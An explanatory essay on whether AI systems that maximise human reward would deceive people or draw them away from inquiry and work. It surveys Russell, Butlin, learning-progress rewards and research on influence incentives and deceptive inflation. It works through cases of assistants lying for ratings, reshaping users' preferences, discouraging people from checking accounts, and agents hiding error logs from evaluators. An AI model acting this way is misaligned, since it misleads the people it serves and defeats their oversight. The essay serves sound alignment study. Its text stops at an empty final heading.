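# Would an AI That Maximises Human Reward Deceive People and Draw Them Away from Inquiry and Work?

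## What "human reward" means and how an AI could maximise it

In the study of learning, human reward loosely means whatever people are disposed to treat as good when they learn from experience, such as food, company or an end to pain. Some AI researchers and philosophers have asked what would happen if an AI system's goal were to get a person as much reward as possible. Some expect that the person would live rather well. Others expect the system to deceive the person and draw them away from pursuits such as inquiry and work, because that would be an easier way to get a high score. Still others think the outcome depends on how the system's reward is scored. Most of the vocabulary in this dispute comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

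In reinforcement learning, someone who picks a film every evening is an agent, picking a film is an action, and the catalogue and the rest of the world are the environment. Each action leads to a new situation and a reward from the environment, a single number that is high if the evening went well. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the agent learns by adjusting its policy as it receives rewards. Learning is difficult partly because the agent has to try things to find out about them. Most unfamiliar films may disappoint, but a viewer who never tries one won't find out that they like thrillers.

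The agent is after the policy with the highest expected total, and the total has to run over some stretch of time, called the horizon. Suppose that familiar comedies yield a reward of 5 every evening, while a course of old classics yields 2 on the first evening and 7 on every evening after that. An agent that counts only tonight chooses the comedies. An agent that counts three evenings chooses the classics, by 16 to 15. Theorists often replace the sharp cut-off with a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward once more for every step of delay:

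G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With these numbers, the comedies are the better choice if γ is below 0.6, and the classics are better if it is above. The best policy changes with γ even though the films and the viewer's tastes stay the same.

### Two learners

The streaming service's recommender system is also an agent. Its actions are the films it puts on the screen, and its environment includes the viewer. Both the viewer and the recommender learn, but from different rewards. The viewer's reward comes from a human reward function, which is a person's innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning. The recommender's is a measured reward, a number its designers chose as a stand-in, such as ratings, clicks, time spent or reported mood. A reward-maximising system chooses its actions to make total measured reward as high as possible, but nothing guarantees that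 this total tracks the viewer's own reward.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a system that sees only a person's behaviour can track their preferences while they are still learning what they like. One example is a film viewer who samples several genres before settling on one, and the paper proves results for two models of such a person. The first assumes only that the viewer does well in the long run, meaning that the average reward they lose per evening, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then keep up with the viewer's favourite by guessing that it is whatever they chose last. But no method can reliably learn how much the viewer likes everything else, because for any method there is some viewer on whom its total error grows in proportion to time. In the second model,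 the viewer chooses each option with a probability that rises with its estimated reward, and the estimates converge on the truth. The frequencies of past choices then let an observer learn the whole pattern of likes and dislikes with increasing accuracy. Real people need not fit the second model, and under the first a system learns enough to offer more of the favourite but too little to judge how much of one thing the person would give up for another.

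A system that acts as well as watches can also change what the person learns. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that helps someone organise a desk while they are still learning which arrangement suits them. In each round of the model, the person asks for an option, the robot carries out that option or another, and only the person experiences the reward. If the robot assumes that people already know what they like and always chooses the most frequent request, the pair can get permanently stuck on an inferior option. The person keeps asking for what has seemed best so far, the robot repeats it, and neither tries the alternative. A robot that allows for learning can do better by sometimes imposing an option nobody asked for, such as an arrangement that turns out to be better for the person's back. This steering is a benefit in the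 model because the robot's objective is the reward the person actually receives. If its objective were a click count, the same power to decide what people try, and so what they come to like, would be much less reassuring.

### Russell's proposal and Butlin's question

Both papers belong to a line of work that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, presented to a wide audience in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that outside the laboratory people can almost never write down everything they care about, and that a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective has reason to resist anyone who interferes. His replacement, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, has three principles: the machine's only objective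 is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others had already formalised the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward at every step, but only the human knows the details of the reward function. The robot therefore gains by learning what the human wants, and the human gains by teaching it. The robot's uncertainty also gives it a reason to let people switch it off, since their trying to do so is evidence that it has misjudged what they want.

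Russell argues that feeds built to maximise clicks will learn to make their users more predictable, and he sees an open problem in keeping AI systems from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. By a preference he means roughly a disposition to choose one thing over another, but people also value things in other ways. *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a 2021 paper by the philosopher Patrick Butlin, asks which of these ways an AI should learn. Besides choices, Butlin lists attitudes such as desires and beliefs about what is good, value estimates that the brain computes unconsciously, and more basic dispositions, including the human reward function. He tests each candidate by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. For human reward, he finds grounds for both optimism and pessimism.

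### Four things that go by the name of reward

Some of the disagreement over that test comes from the word itself, which people use for at least four different things.

In one sense, a reward is an event in the world. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a review of the neuroscience, defines rewards as objects or events that lead an animal to approach them, teach it to do so again and arouse positive feelings. It includes money and even mental events. Butlin counts only what people are innately disposed to treat as good, such as food, sex and some kinds of social contact, or as bad, such as injury and illness. He excludes ice cream, books and particular friendships because people have to learn to value them. Learned values depend on a person's circumstances, whereas the reward function is what they are learned from, so it has some claim to be more fundamental. People may not have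 exactly one such function, though. Butlin notes that the brain seems to use several systems to learn values, and these may differ in what counts as a reward for them.

The reward signal is the internal response in the brain that drives a person's learning. An event usually sets it off, but a memory or a hallucination can too. The response to an event can also change with learning. In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in monkeys working for drops of apple juice. Early in training, many of the cells fired when the juice arrived. Later they fired at the light that announced the juice and no longer responded to the juice. When the expected juice didn't come, their activity fell below its resting level. The cells seem to signal a prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward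 it expected, rather than the reward itself. The theory's single number probably sums up many signals in the brain rather than matching one.

Pleasure is a third thing, though everyday speech confuses it with the other two. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention*, another review, attributes some of the confusion in its field to the everyday word "reward", and separates pleasure from the learning that reward produces and from the motivation to seek it. The three are connected but can occur separately. How pleasure relates to reward is unsettled, and the answer matters because if pleasure simply is reward, then a lifetime in Robert Nozick's Experience Machine, an imagined device that supplies pleasant but unreal experiences, would be a highly rewarding life.

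Recorded behaviour is the last of the four and the only one that most AI systems have access to. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that research on recommender systems commonly assumes people find the items they are most likely to engage with the most rewarding. But a viewer who falls asleep with a series running adds to the hours watched without enjoying them. Cleaner data would not be enough to solve the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that behaviour alone, even with a preference for simple explanations, cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences, so some assumption about how people choose has to come from outside the data. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, add that the reward functions people give to AI systems often mix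 what they want for its own sake with what they want as a means. Someone who scrolls through job advertisements every night wants a job, but a system that scored the scrolling as good in itself would do best by keeping them unemployed.

Richer data narrows the gap between what a system measures and what a person finds rewarding, but does not close it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), inspired by David Silver and Richard Sutton's call the same year for AI that learns from its own experience, proposes training models on their ordinary conversations with users. These carry far more information than a thumbs up or down, but they are still a record of behaviour. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, instead defines kindness in a machine as a motivation to maximise another individual's reward. The machine has no access to that reward, so in the proposed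 algorithm it writes a reply, writes the other person's next message, swaps the names, and trains on the reward that its own scoring rules would give to someone in that position. Hewson concedes that this assumes people want what the model wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the more general point that a person's true well-being is not directly observable, so a system must work from an estimate, and its actions can alter the preferences it is estimating.

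### What would make such a life good or bad

Whether it matters that a system maximises one of these things and misses the others depends on what is good for people. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) uses "well-being" to mean what is good for someone in itself, apart from its effects, and discusses three leading theories of it. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. According to desire-satisfaction theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. A hedonist would judge how good an evening at the cinema was for someone by how pleasant it was. An objective-list theorist can say that an evening spent learning Greek would have been better for the same person,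 even if they enjoyed it less and never wished for it.

Butlin takes his list of goods from the philosopher Guy Fletcher. It includes experiences such as pleasure, social goods such as friendship, and perfectionist goods, which include knowledge, achievement, the development of one's abilities, and excellence in work and play. Butlin thinks the perfectionist goods are the most likely to be missing from a life high in reward. Inquiry matters here mainly because it stands for knowledge and the use of reason, and work because it stands for achievement and skill.

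The theories also disagree about what a person loses by giving up inquiry and work. On a hedonist view, someone an AI has coaxed out of a demanding career is worse off only if they end up with less pleasure. On a desire view, they are worse off only if they wanted the career, which is a problem if the AI can change what they want. Only an objective-list theory counts the loss of the work as a harm in its own right.

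### Deception and the two parts of the question

Deception here means causing someone to hold a false belief because the falsehood serves the deceiver's goal. An AI system meets this definition if it produces the falsehood because doing so raises its score, whether or not it has intentions in the human sense.

An AI that maximises human reward may deceive the person it serves. An assistant scored on approval tells a user that a weak business plan is excellent, and the pleased user gives it a high rating. The AI may also lead that person to deceive others, for example by encouraging a job applicant to invent a qualification, since the resulting salary and admiration are rewarding to the applicant. These problems have different causes, and better measurement would not fix both. The applicant's reward may really go up, while the employer and the honest rival are harmed. Hewson admits that a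 machine that is kind only to its user has no reason to refuse when the user asks it to be unkind to somebody else. The entrepreneur's case is harder to classify because it depends on what the score measures. If the score is a rating, false praise raises it as long as the user does not see through the praise. If the score were the user's own reward over many years, false praise would raise it only if the illusion of success lasted and were as rewarding as success.

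The question is whether a reward-maximising system would deceive people, in either way, and draw them away from inquiry and work, and whether it would do so in general. An experiment in which one system lies to raise its ratings shows that this can happen under one measure, with one horizon and one group of users. The general claim is much stronger because it has to hold when the measure, horizon and users change, and the film example shows how easily a change of horizon can reverse which policy is best. Slowly reshaping somebody's tastes does nothing for a system that maximises only tonight's reward, but it might greatly increase the reward of a system that maximises over the next ten years. Alternatively, lies might come to light over those ten years, and honest advice might score higher.

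## The view that a life high in reward would be a good life

The hopeful answer to Butlin's question is that a system that maximised human reward would have little reason to draw people away from inquiry and work, because people find learning and achievement rewarding in themselves. This answer applies to a system that has somehow learned a person's own reward function and promotes whatever that function rewards. It does not apply to a system that maximises clicks or ratings, except where these happen to track the person's reward.

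### Why anyone would aim at the reward function

Twin sisters who grow up apart might come to love different things, one cricket and the other choral singing, though both may have learned from much the same innate rewards, such as company and approval. If they had swapped homes, they might well have swapped passions, but their reward functions would have stayed the same. This is why Butlin calls the reward function a person's most fundamental values. His definition needs the word "innate" because learned values also steer later learning. People aren't born valuing money, but once they learn to, they soon learn to value a job that pays well.

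This has a practical attraction when applied to an AI system. A system that aimed only at what the first sister already values would buy her cricket tickets for the rest of her life, whereas one that aimed at her reward function would have a reason to take her to a choir rehearsal.

Fundamental values may still be bad guides. *Reward Function Design*, a set of notes on how reward shapes motivation in brains and machines, gives the example of people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. Their reward function would treat the drug as good, but they act on their learned values, which treat it as bad. Some people with an addiction go further and take a medicine, such as naltrexone for opioids, that changes what they will find rewarding. In these cases, nearly everyone would want an AI to side with the learned values.

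*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses a more general reason for suspicion. Evolutionary debunking arguments claim that natural selection shaped human values without regard to whether they are correct, and conclude that people aren't justified in trusting them. Dale and Saad compare this to learning that you believe baobabs are native to Australia only because of a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your grounds for it. An innate reward function is about as direct a product of natural selection as any value could be. But the argument is extremely controversial, as Dale and Saad acknowledge, and it would also weaken the rival views, since desires and preferences that people learn from innate rewards inherit whatever is wrong with those rewards.

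A different challenge is that reward is not what people value. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that a reward signal is evidence about a further quantity, which he calls basic value, that the mind estimates and pursues. He compares reward signals to signals from the retina, which people use as evidence of what they want to know, such as how far away a thing is. Someone who wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories has revised their estimate of its basic value by reasoning. On this account, a life high in reward would usually be high in what the person is after, because the evidence is usually sound. The exception would be where the signal is systematically misleading, as when it responds to sugar but what matters is healthy eating.

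### The test and the list of goods

Butlin's argument doesn't depend on the reward function being fundamental. His criterion is that a life which scored highly on the target must be good for the person living it. This is a necessary condition, so several targets might meet it, and it concerns only that person. Dale and Saad similarly argue that there may be nothing wrong with an assistant that follows its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only that user, but that no one person's whims should govern a system that can shape the whole future.

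Butlin applies the criterion by using the goods on objective lists as a rule of thumb, which doesn't require accepting the objective-list theory. A hedonist can agree that friendship is a dependable source of pleasure, and a desire theorist can agree that nearly everybody wants it, so a life without friends should worry supporters of all three theories.

People are disposed to treat food as good and injury and illness as bad, so a life high in reward would include plenty to eat and little physical suffering. Butlin assumes that people can get high levels of reward from social interaction only through real friendships and family relationships. If so, the life would include those too, and he judges that it would be good in important ways. The person would presumably be happy if the rest of their life went well.

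A life high in reward is less certain to include virtue than friendship, though both are on the list, because a lie like the job applicant's may bring more reward than honesty would.

The largest gap is in the perfectionist goods. Someone whose AI system cooks, pays the bills, books the doctor and keeps the house full of friends could have every good in the last two paragraphs, except perhaps virtue, without pursuing a single project. Most people now acquire skills partly because a trade brings in money and respect. Once a machine supplies the food and the company, much of that reason disappears, and the optimistic case depends heavily on whether learning and achieving are rewarding in their own right.

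### Learning progress as a reward

Butlin thinks inquiry and work are probably innately rewarding. He cites the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who argue that people have intrinsic motivation, a drive to learn, explore, play and achieve goals for its own sake. *Value Internalization* (2024), a paper on how learners acquire values from social reward, mentions the pride people may take in their work when nobody is watching, and says natural selection probably shaped rewards of this kind. Butlin's definition of reward includes only innate rewards. If schools had to instil the love of learning, it would be a learned value like a taste for ice cream, and a system that maximised innate reward could let it fade.

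There is some evidence that exploration is innately rewarding. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, review the psychological literature and report that exploration can be rewarding in itself, not only because animals learn that it leads to food. They also point out that infants often ignore the toys adults pick for them and have more fun with keys or magazines.

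None of this explains what exactly is rewarding about exploring. Butlin draws a partial explanation from AI research, where Oudeyer and his colleagues, and before them Jürgen Schmidhuber, built systems that receive a reward for learning progress. A learner of this kind constantly predicts what will happen next and compares the prediction with what does happen. The gap is its prediction error, and learning progress is the amount by which the error has fallen:

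learning progress = average error earlier − average error now

In the version by Oudeyer and colleagues, the learner is a robot that predicts what its sensors will register after each action. It compares its recent average error in one kind of activity with the average about fifteen attempts earlier. The reward is negative if its predictions have got worse.

Suppose a person spends an hour on each of three activities. Their prediction error runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (hopeless guessing). For a puzzle, the error is how badly they misjudge which moves will work. The figures are invented.

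| Activity | Error at the start | Error after an hour | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puzzle at the edge of their ability | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A puzzle they have already mastered | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Guessing the next flicker of static on a screen | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The hard puzzle and the static begin with the same prediction error, but only the puzzle can be learned. If error itself were the reward, static would be as attractive as the puzzle. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that a robot rewarded this way might keep running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. The mastered puzzle is almost perfectly predictable and yields almost no reward of this kind, so a life of comfortable routine would earn little of it.

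Progress also slows. If the error on the hard puzzle falls from 0.50 to 0.30 in the second hour and to 0.20 in the third, the reward drops from 0.40 to 0.20 to 0.10, and the person does better to move on to something harder. Oudeyer and colleagues saw this pattern when they put a robot on a baby's play mat with objects to manipulate. It began with what was easy to learn, gradually moved to harder things and avoided situations where it could learn nothing, although nobody had programmed the order. The experiment shows that such a reward can produce an orderly course of development. It doesn't show whether human brains compute anything like this reward, though the idea fits older proposals in psychology that people most enjoy challenges just above their current level.

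Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, applies the idea much more widely. His learner keeps a model of everything it has experienced. Its reward, which he calls fun, is the improvement in that model, measured by how much more compactly the model can describe the same experiences. He thinks this explains why a physicist looks for a new law, a comedian invents a joke and a listener enjoys a song with an unfamiliar harmony. It also explains why a learner wouldn't retire to a dark room, which would soon become boring because there would be nothing left to learn.

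### Why the system would supply problems

An AI system tasked with maximising this reward for the person with the puzzle would do best to withhold the solution. Reading it would teach them a little, and their error on puzzles of that type might fall from 0.90 to 0.85, a gain of 0.05. If the system instead let them struggle and offered a hint when they were stuck, they would gain the full 0.40. Once their progress slowed, it would find them another problem of the right difficulty, as a good tutor would. It might still do their laundry, since a person who has washed a thousand shirts learns nothing from washing another.

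The argument holds only if the system plans some way ahead. Schmidhuber complains that the robot on the play mat considers only its next step, so it will take a small reward now over many huge ones later. A system that short-sighted would not start anyone on Greek if the first weeks of grammar brought less progress than a new word game.

It also assumes that learning is rewarding enough to compete with everything else people find rewarding. Oudeyer and colleagues suggest combining learning progress with other rewards in a weighted sum. If people's weights strongly favour comfort and company, a system would offer them problems only when nothing more rewarding could fill the time. An optimist can reply that people get enough of many competing rewards each day. For example, food is rewarding when people are hungry, but dinner takes an hour and leaves much of the evening free for learning.

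### Games, praise and the feeling of achievement

Even if all this is right, the person might never do anything most people would call inquiry or work. Schmidhuber illustrates his theory with an environment full of red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains static. The learner soon finds that the best policy is to open the next unopened red box. He means this to show that a learner can discover where progress is available, but a person who opened red boxes all their life would have missed a great deal. A game designer could supply thousands of equivalent levels, each slightly harder than the last. The formula treats learning an invented rule the same as learning a law of nature, and the game might well give more reward than studying nature, because its designer controls the difficulty.

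An optimist can answer part of this by pointing out that Butlin's list of perfectionist goods includes excellence in play as well as excellence in work. Somebody who becomes excellent at a complex game has developed abilities and exercised reason. But they lack knowledge of the world outside the game, and any achievement that matters to people who don't play.

The optimist can add that a single game can provide only limited reward. The total reduction in error within one activity is the starting error minus the final one, so a game that starts at 0.90 can never yield more than 0.90. Making the player forget and relearn wouldn't help, because the rise in error counts against the score. A new game that resembles the old ones starts with a low error, so it can yield little. The system would have to keep finding new kinds of pattern, and the sciences, languages and crafts already contain an enormous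 supply. This answers the worry about shallow games, but it is less convincing against a system capable enough to keep inventing deep ones.

There may also be ways to collect the reward without learning anything. Oudeyer and colleagues noticed a flaw in earlier designs, which compared a robot's error now with its error a moment ago, even if it had changed activities in between. Suppose a person turns from a chess problem, where their error is 0.90, to an easy crossword, where it is 0.20. On that measure they have made progress of 0.70, more than an hour of real learning earned in the table. A robot with such a reward would keep switching activities and neglect its skills, so Oudeyer and colleagues compare errors only within the same kind of activity. If human brains make the cruder comparison, a reward-maximising system could increase people's reward by keeping them switching from task to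 task.

Achievement needs a separate argument, because learning progress accounts for knowledge and ability at most. Someone can learn a great deal about bridges without building one. Butlin says only that other rewards may explain other aspects of intrinsic motivation, so that a high-reward life would involve achievement and excellence too. Pride is an obvious candidate, but people can feel proud without having achieved much. *Reward Function Design* describes pride as the reward people get from imagining how their friends or idols would react to seeing them now. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud putting on a pair, even alone in their bedroom. If pride works this way, it depends on what people believe about themselves. A system could then make a novelist proud by helping them write a fine book, which takes years, or by convincing them in an afternoon that their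 draft is already fine.

Defenders of this view can reply that imagined approval is much less rewarding than impressing someone who is actually present. The novelist will sooner or later show the draft to an editor, and a system that counts reward over many years would have to allow for the disappointment. This reply is strong when other people judge the work and the person hears what they think, but it weakens as the system gains control over whose opinions reach the person.

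An optimist can also say that the criterion requires only that the high-reward life be good, not that it be the best available. Good food, close friends, health and a series of absorbing games might add up to a good life by most people's standards. That life could still be worse than the one the same person would have had as a nurse or a historian, and anyone who thinks an AI should not deprive people of the better life will want a stricter test.

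### Butlin's own verdict

Butlin stops well short of recommending that AI systems maximise human reward. His argument about friendship rests on a supposition, and he calls the learning-progress account a partial explanation. He also advises wariness of any target that would give a high score to a life of simulated experience or direct brain stimulation. He weighs his reasons for optimism against empirical and conceptual problems in applying reinforcement learning theory to human psychology, which concern where reward arises, how it relates to pleasure and whether people have reward functions at all. In the abstract, too, he attributes reward functions to people only "if we engage in reinforcement learning".

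## The view that reward maximisers will deceive people and draw them from inquiry and work

A reward-maximising system has no reason to take people as they are. The hopeful view assumes that people stay as they are, and considers only what sort of life would reward them most. Somebody's innate reward function may be fixed, but what they believe, feel and want can change, and all of it affects how much reward an event brings them. In reinforcement learning terms, the person is part of the system's environment, just as the film catalogue is, so the system can also raise its score by changing the person.

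Telling the novelist that their draft is already fine changes a belief, but a system can also change what people want. A woman might want to play the violin well and have an assistant that is scored on how satisfied she says she is each evening. Helping her practise would take years and include many bad evenings. If the assistant gradually interests her in something easier, until she no longer minds that she can't play, its score rises sooner, and nothing in the scoring favours helping her practise instead.

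Leaving her beliefs and wishes alone would be the assistant's best policy only if no change it could make to them would raise its score. She got them from her parents, her teachers and a concert she heard when she was nine, and nobody selected them to maximise that score, so it would be an odd coincidence if they did.

This argument applies especially to inquiry and work because both bring a lot of disappointment for each success. Most experiments fail, and most first novels go unpublished. People who investigate things also tend to find out when someone has misled them, so a system that gains from a falsehood also gains if the person loses the habit of checking. This is why deceiving people and drawing them away from inquiry tend to go together.

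### From smiles to scores

The argument grew out of a dispute about a proposal to make machines love people. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into much more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour and human unhappiness would discourage it.

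Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that a superintelligent machine with such values might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that distinguishes a human face from a picture of one. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one kind of neural network.

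Hibbard's answer works well against the molecular smileys, but a perfect recogniser would still register a person smiling because of a drug or a comforting lie, since that person really is smiling. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes machines that would act on people in this way. A machine whose goal is to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one whose goal is to make them happy might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains.

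Hibbard did see that the score needed protection. His slide *What is This Thing Called Love?* rules out using a single average of human happiness and says that the machine must get no reinforcement for killing unhappy people. An average can rise when an unhappy person dies. If three people have happiness levels of 8, 7 and 3, the average is 6, and it rises to 7.5 if the third person dies. Hibbard also wants the machine to value people as a mother values every child, and to leave them alone when they want. The last requirement differs in kind from the others because it limits what the machine may do, however much it would gain by doing it.

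Yudkowsky's *Happiness maximizer*, a short outline, describes how such proposals tend to develop. The proposer starts with smiling faces, then retreats to pleasure, happiness, "true happiness", and finally a machine that does what its makers mean. The word "just", as in "just make people happy", gradually drops out. Yudkowsky asserts, but doesn't argue, that a happiness maximiser would go wrong, though the sequence fairly describes Hibbard's revisions.

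Later writers moved the worry from imagined machines to existing training methods. Bengio and colleagues (2025) argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that current ways of training AI could produce systems that deceive people and pursue goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and said that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The transcript *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) opens with a summary that attributes this risk to training that produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. It adds that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly.

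Hibbard's machine was meant to maximise happiness, while the models Christiano is worried about mostly learn from graders and automatic tests that have little to do with happiness. If these models lie to get higher scores, that is evidence about a system that maximises human reward only to the extent that lying would also raise human reward.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) express the point about the person and the environment mathematically. In their model, the person has a "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what happens. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's state. These changing reward functions are closer to what Butlin calls learned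 values than to an innate reward function.

Their main example is a man called Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and his first exposure scores −100. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the total after H exposures compares with it as follows:

total = −100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

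Influencing Bob lowers the system's score by 100 points with a horizon of one step and leaves it unchanged with a horizon of two. With any longer horizon it raises the score, and over thirty steps the gain is 2,800 points. Carroll and colleagues call this an influence incentive, meaning that every best-scoring policy changes what the person believes, feels or wants, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing.

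The totals come from asking Bob at each step how much he likes what he is getting. Recommender systems that learn from clicks do much the same, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The original Bob would never want to see conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the converted Bob would always want to see them, even if he stopped believing. No policy is best by both standards, so someone has to decide which Bob's preferences to use.

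The paper's other main example is closer to the case of inquiry and work. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt, and she is truly satisfied. If she had asked for help to finish a thesis, an assistant with the same training might have soothed her worries about never finishing it.

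An influence incentive is not always bad, though. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. Suppose Bob hates his first Greek lesson and loves every one after that. Most people would think well of the teacher who got him through the first lesson.

### What the theorem requires

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for cases where the person starts in one of two possible cognitive states. A particular action by the system moves them into the other, and nothing moves them back. (Bob's case doesn't quite fit, because he reverts if the system stops.) If the system's best possible long-run average reward per step is higher by some definite margin after the change than if it never makes the change, then for a long enough horizon every best-scoring policy makes the change.

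A reward maximiser can gain by changing what a person cares about, because the loss of reward is temporary and the gain recurs every day afterwards. Suppose that getting a doctoral student to lose interest in her research lowers the system's total reward by 500 points, through weeks of guilt and quarrels with her family, and that afterwards her days score 7 on average instead of 6. After 500 of those days the system has made up the loss, and from then on it is ahead. A larger loss or a smaller daily gain would only postpone that day.

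If her days would average 5 after the change, the theorem gives the system no reason to interfere with her research. If somebody idle averages 6 and would average 7 in a laboratory, it implies that the system will draw them into science. The result therefore doesn't favour idleness over work, and much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists comes down to which life has the higher average. Someone who believes that learning is among the most rewarding things a person can do will expect the engaged life to average higher, while someone who thinks people value learning even though it is rather unrewarding will expect the opposite.

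### When a lie pays

Telling someone a falsehood is one way to change their cognitive state, and whether it pays depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false report of success earns the system 1 point now and an honest report of failure earns 0. If the person discovers the lie while the scoring continues, the system loses 3. Where q is the chance of discovery,

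expected gain from lying = 1 − 3q

so lying pays whenever q is below one third. At one in five the system gains 0.4 on average, and at one in two it loses 0.5. A discovery that comes after the scoring has stopped costs the system nothing, which makes the length of the horizon important here too.

The system can also affect q, which can give it a reason to draw people away from inquiry so that it can deceive them. Suppose a shop owner would catch a false profit figure half the time if she went through her own accounts, but only one time in five if she left them to her assistant. While she does the accounts herself, honesty earns the assistant more than lying. Once she leaves them to the assistant, lying earns it 0.4 per report, so an assistant that plans ahead has a reason to get her to hand them over, whether or not she would enjoy the free time.

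A heavier penalty deters lying less if it can be imposed only once, because each further lie then adds less to the expected penalty. Suppose that a system loses 8 points if it is caught, however many lies the owner discovers, and that q is one in five. A single lie then loses 0.6 points on average. Ten separate lies told on the same day earn 10 points, and the owner has about an 89% chance of catching at least one. The expected penalty is therefore about 7.1 points, and the system gains about 2.9 on average. Real people usually get angrier with each lie they uncover, so the result may not hold for them.

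These calculations assume that the system can tell a lie from the truth and chooses between them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, show that training can favour deception without the system making any such calculation. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of an AI system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the system learns to score highly on those predictions. In their version, the system sees everything that happened, but the people judging it see only part. They form a belief about the rest and prefer whatever they believe went better, so the system learns to maximise how good its work looks.

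In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent must install two pieces of software. If the second installation fails, an error message appears in the log, unless the agent has added an instruction that suppresses error messages. A person who finds nothing in the log about the second installation can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If they think hiding is unlikely, that log looks better to them than one containing an error, and the agent learns to hide its errors. If the person is suspicious enough, the agent has no incentive to hide them. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on this example, the agents switched between hiding errors and not hiding them at exactly the level of suspicion their calculations predicted.

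They go on to prove that if such training favours a worse policy because it looks better than the best one, people must overestimate that policy more, or underestimate it less, than they would the best one. This follows because how good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus any overestimate by the person, minus any underestimate. Suppose the best policy is worth 10 but looks like 8, because the person underestimates it by 2, while the policy that training favours is worth 6 but looks like 9, because the person overestimates it by 3. Here the overestimate is higher and the underestimate is lower. Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when a system raises the overestimate to look better. They call it "overjustification" when a system reduces the underestimate at the expense of the work itself, and they compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving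 how much they did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Overjustification wastes the supervisor's time but gives them accurate information. The theorem guarantees only that at least one of the two faults will occur, so it doesn't guarantee deception. It also assumes that training has led the system away from the best policy, and that the same events always look the same to the supervisor. A supervisor who knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge wouldn't misjudge it, though Lang and colleagues regard this as unrealistic.

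As a remedy, they also tried letting the learning method take into account how little the person sees. In four small tests with a simulated person, the ordinary method never found the best policy and the amended one found it three times. In the remaining test, the agent still hid its errors. The person's preferences in that example don't contain enough information to show how the person views a hidden error, and collecting more of the same preferences wouldn't help.

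The model leaves out one way the system could deceive people, because the system never reports its own results in words. Lang and colleagues mention but set aside the case of an AI that manages someone's investments and assures them that the investments are growing. The model may also be too harsh on the system for the present question, because the person in it wants working software and gains nothing from merely believing that it works.

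### Deceiving other people

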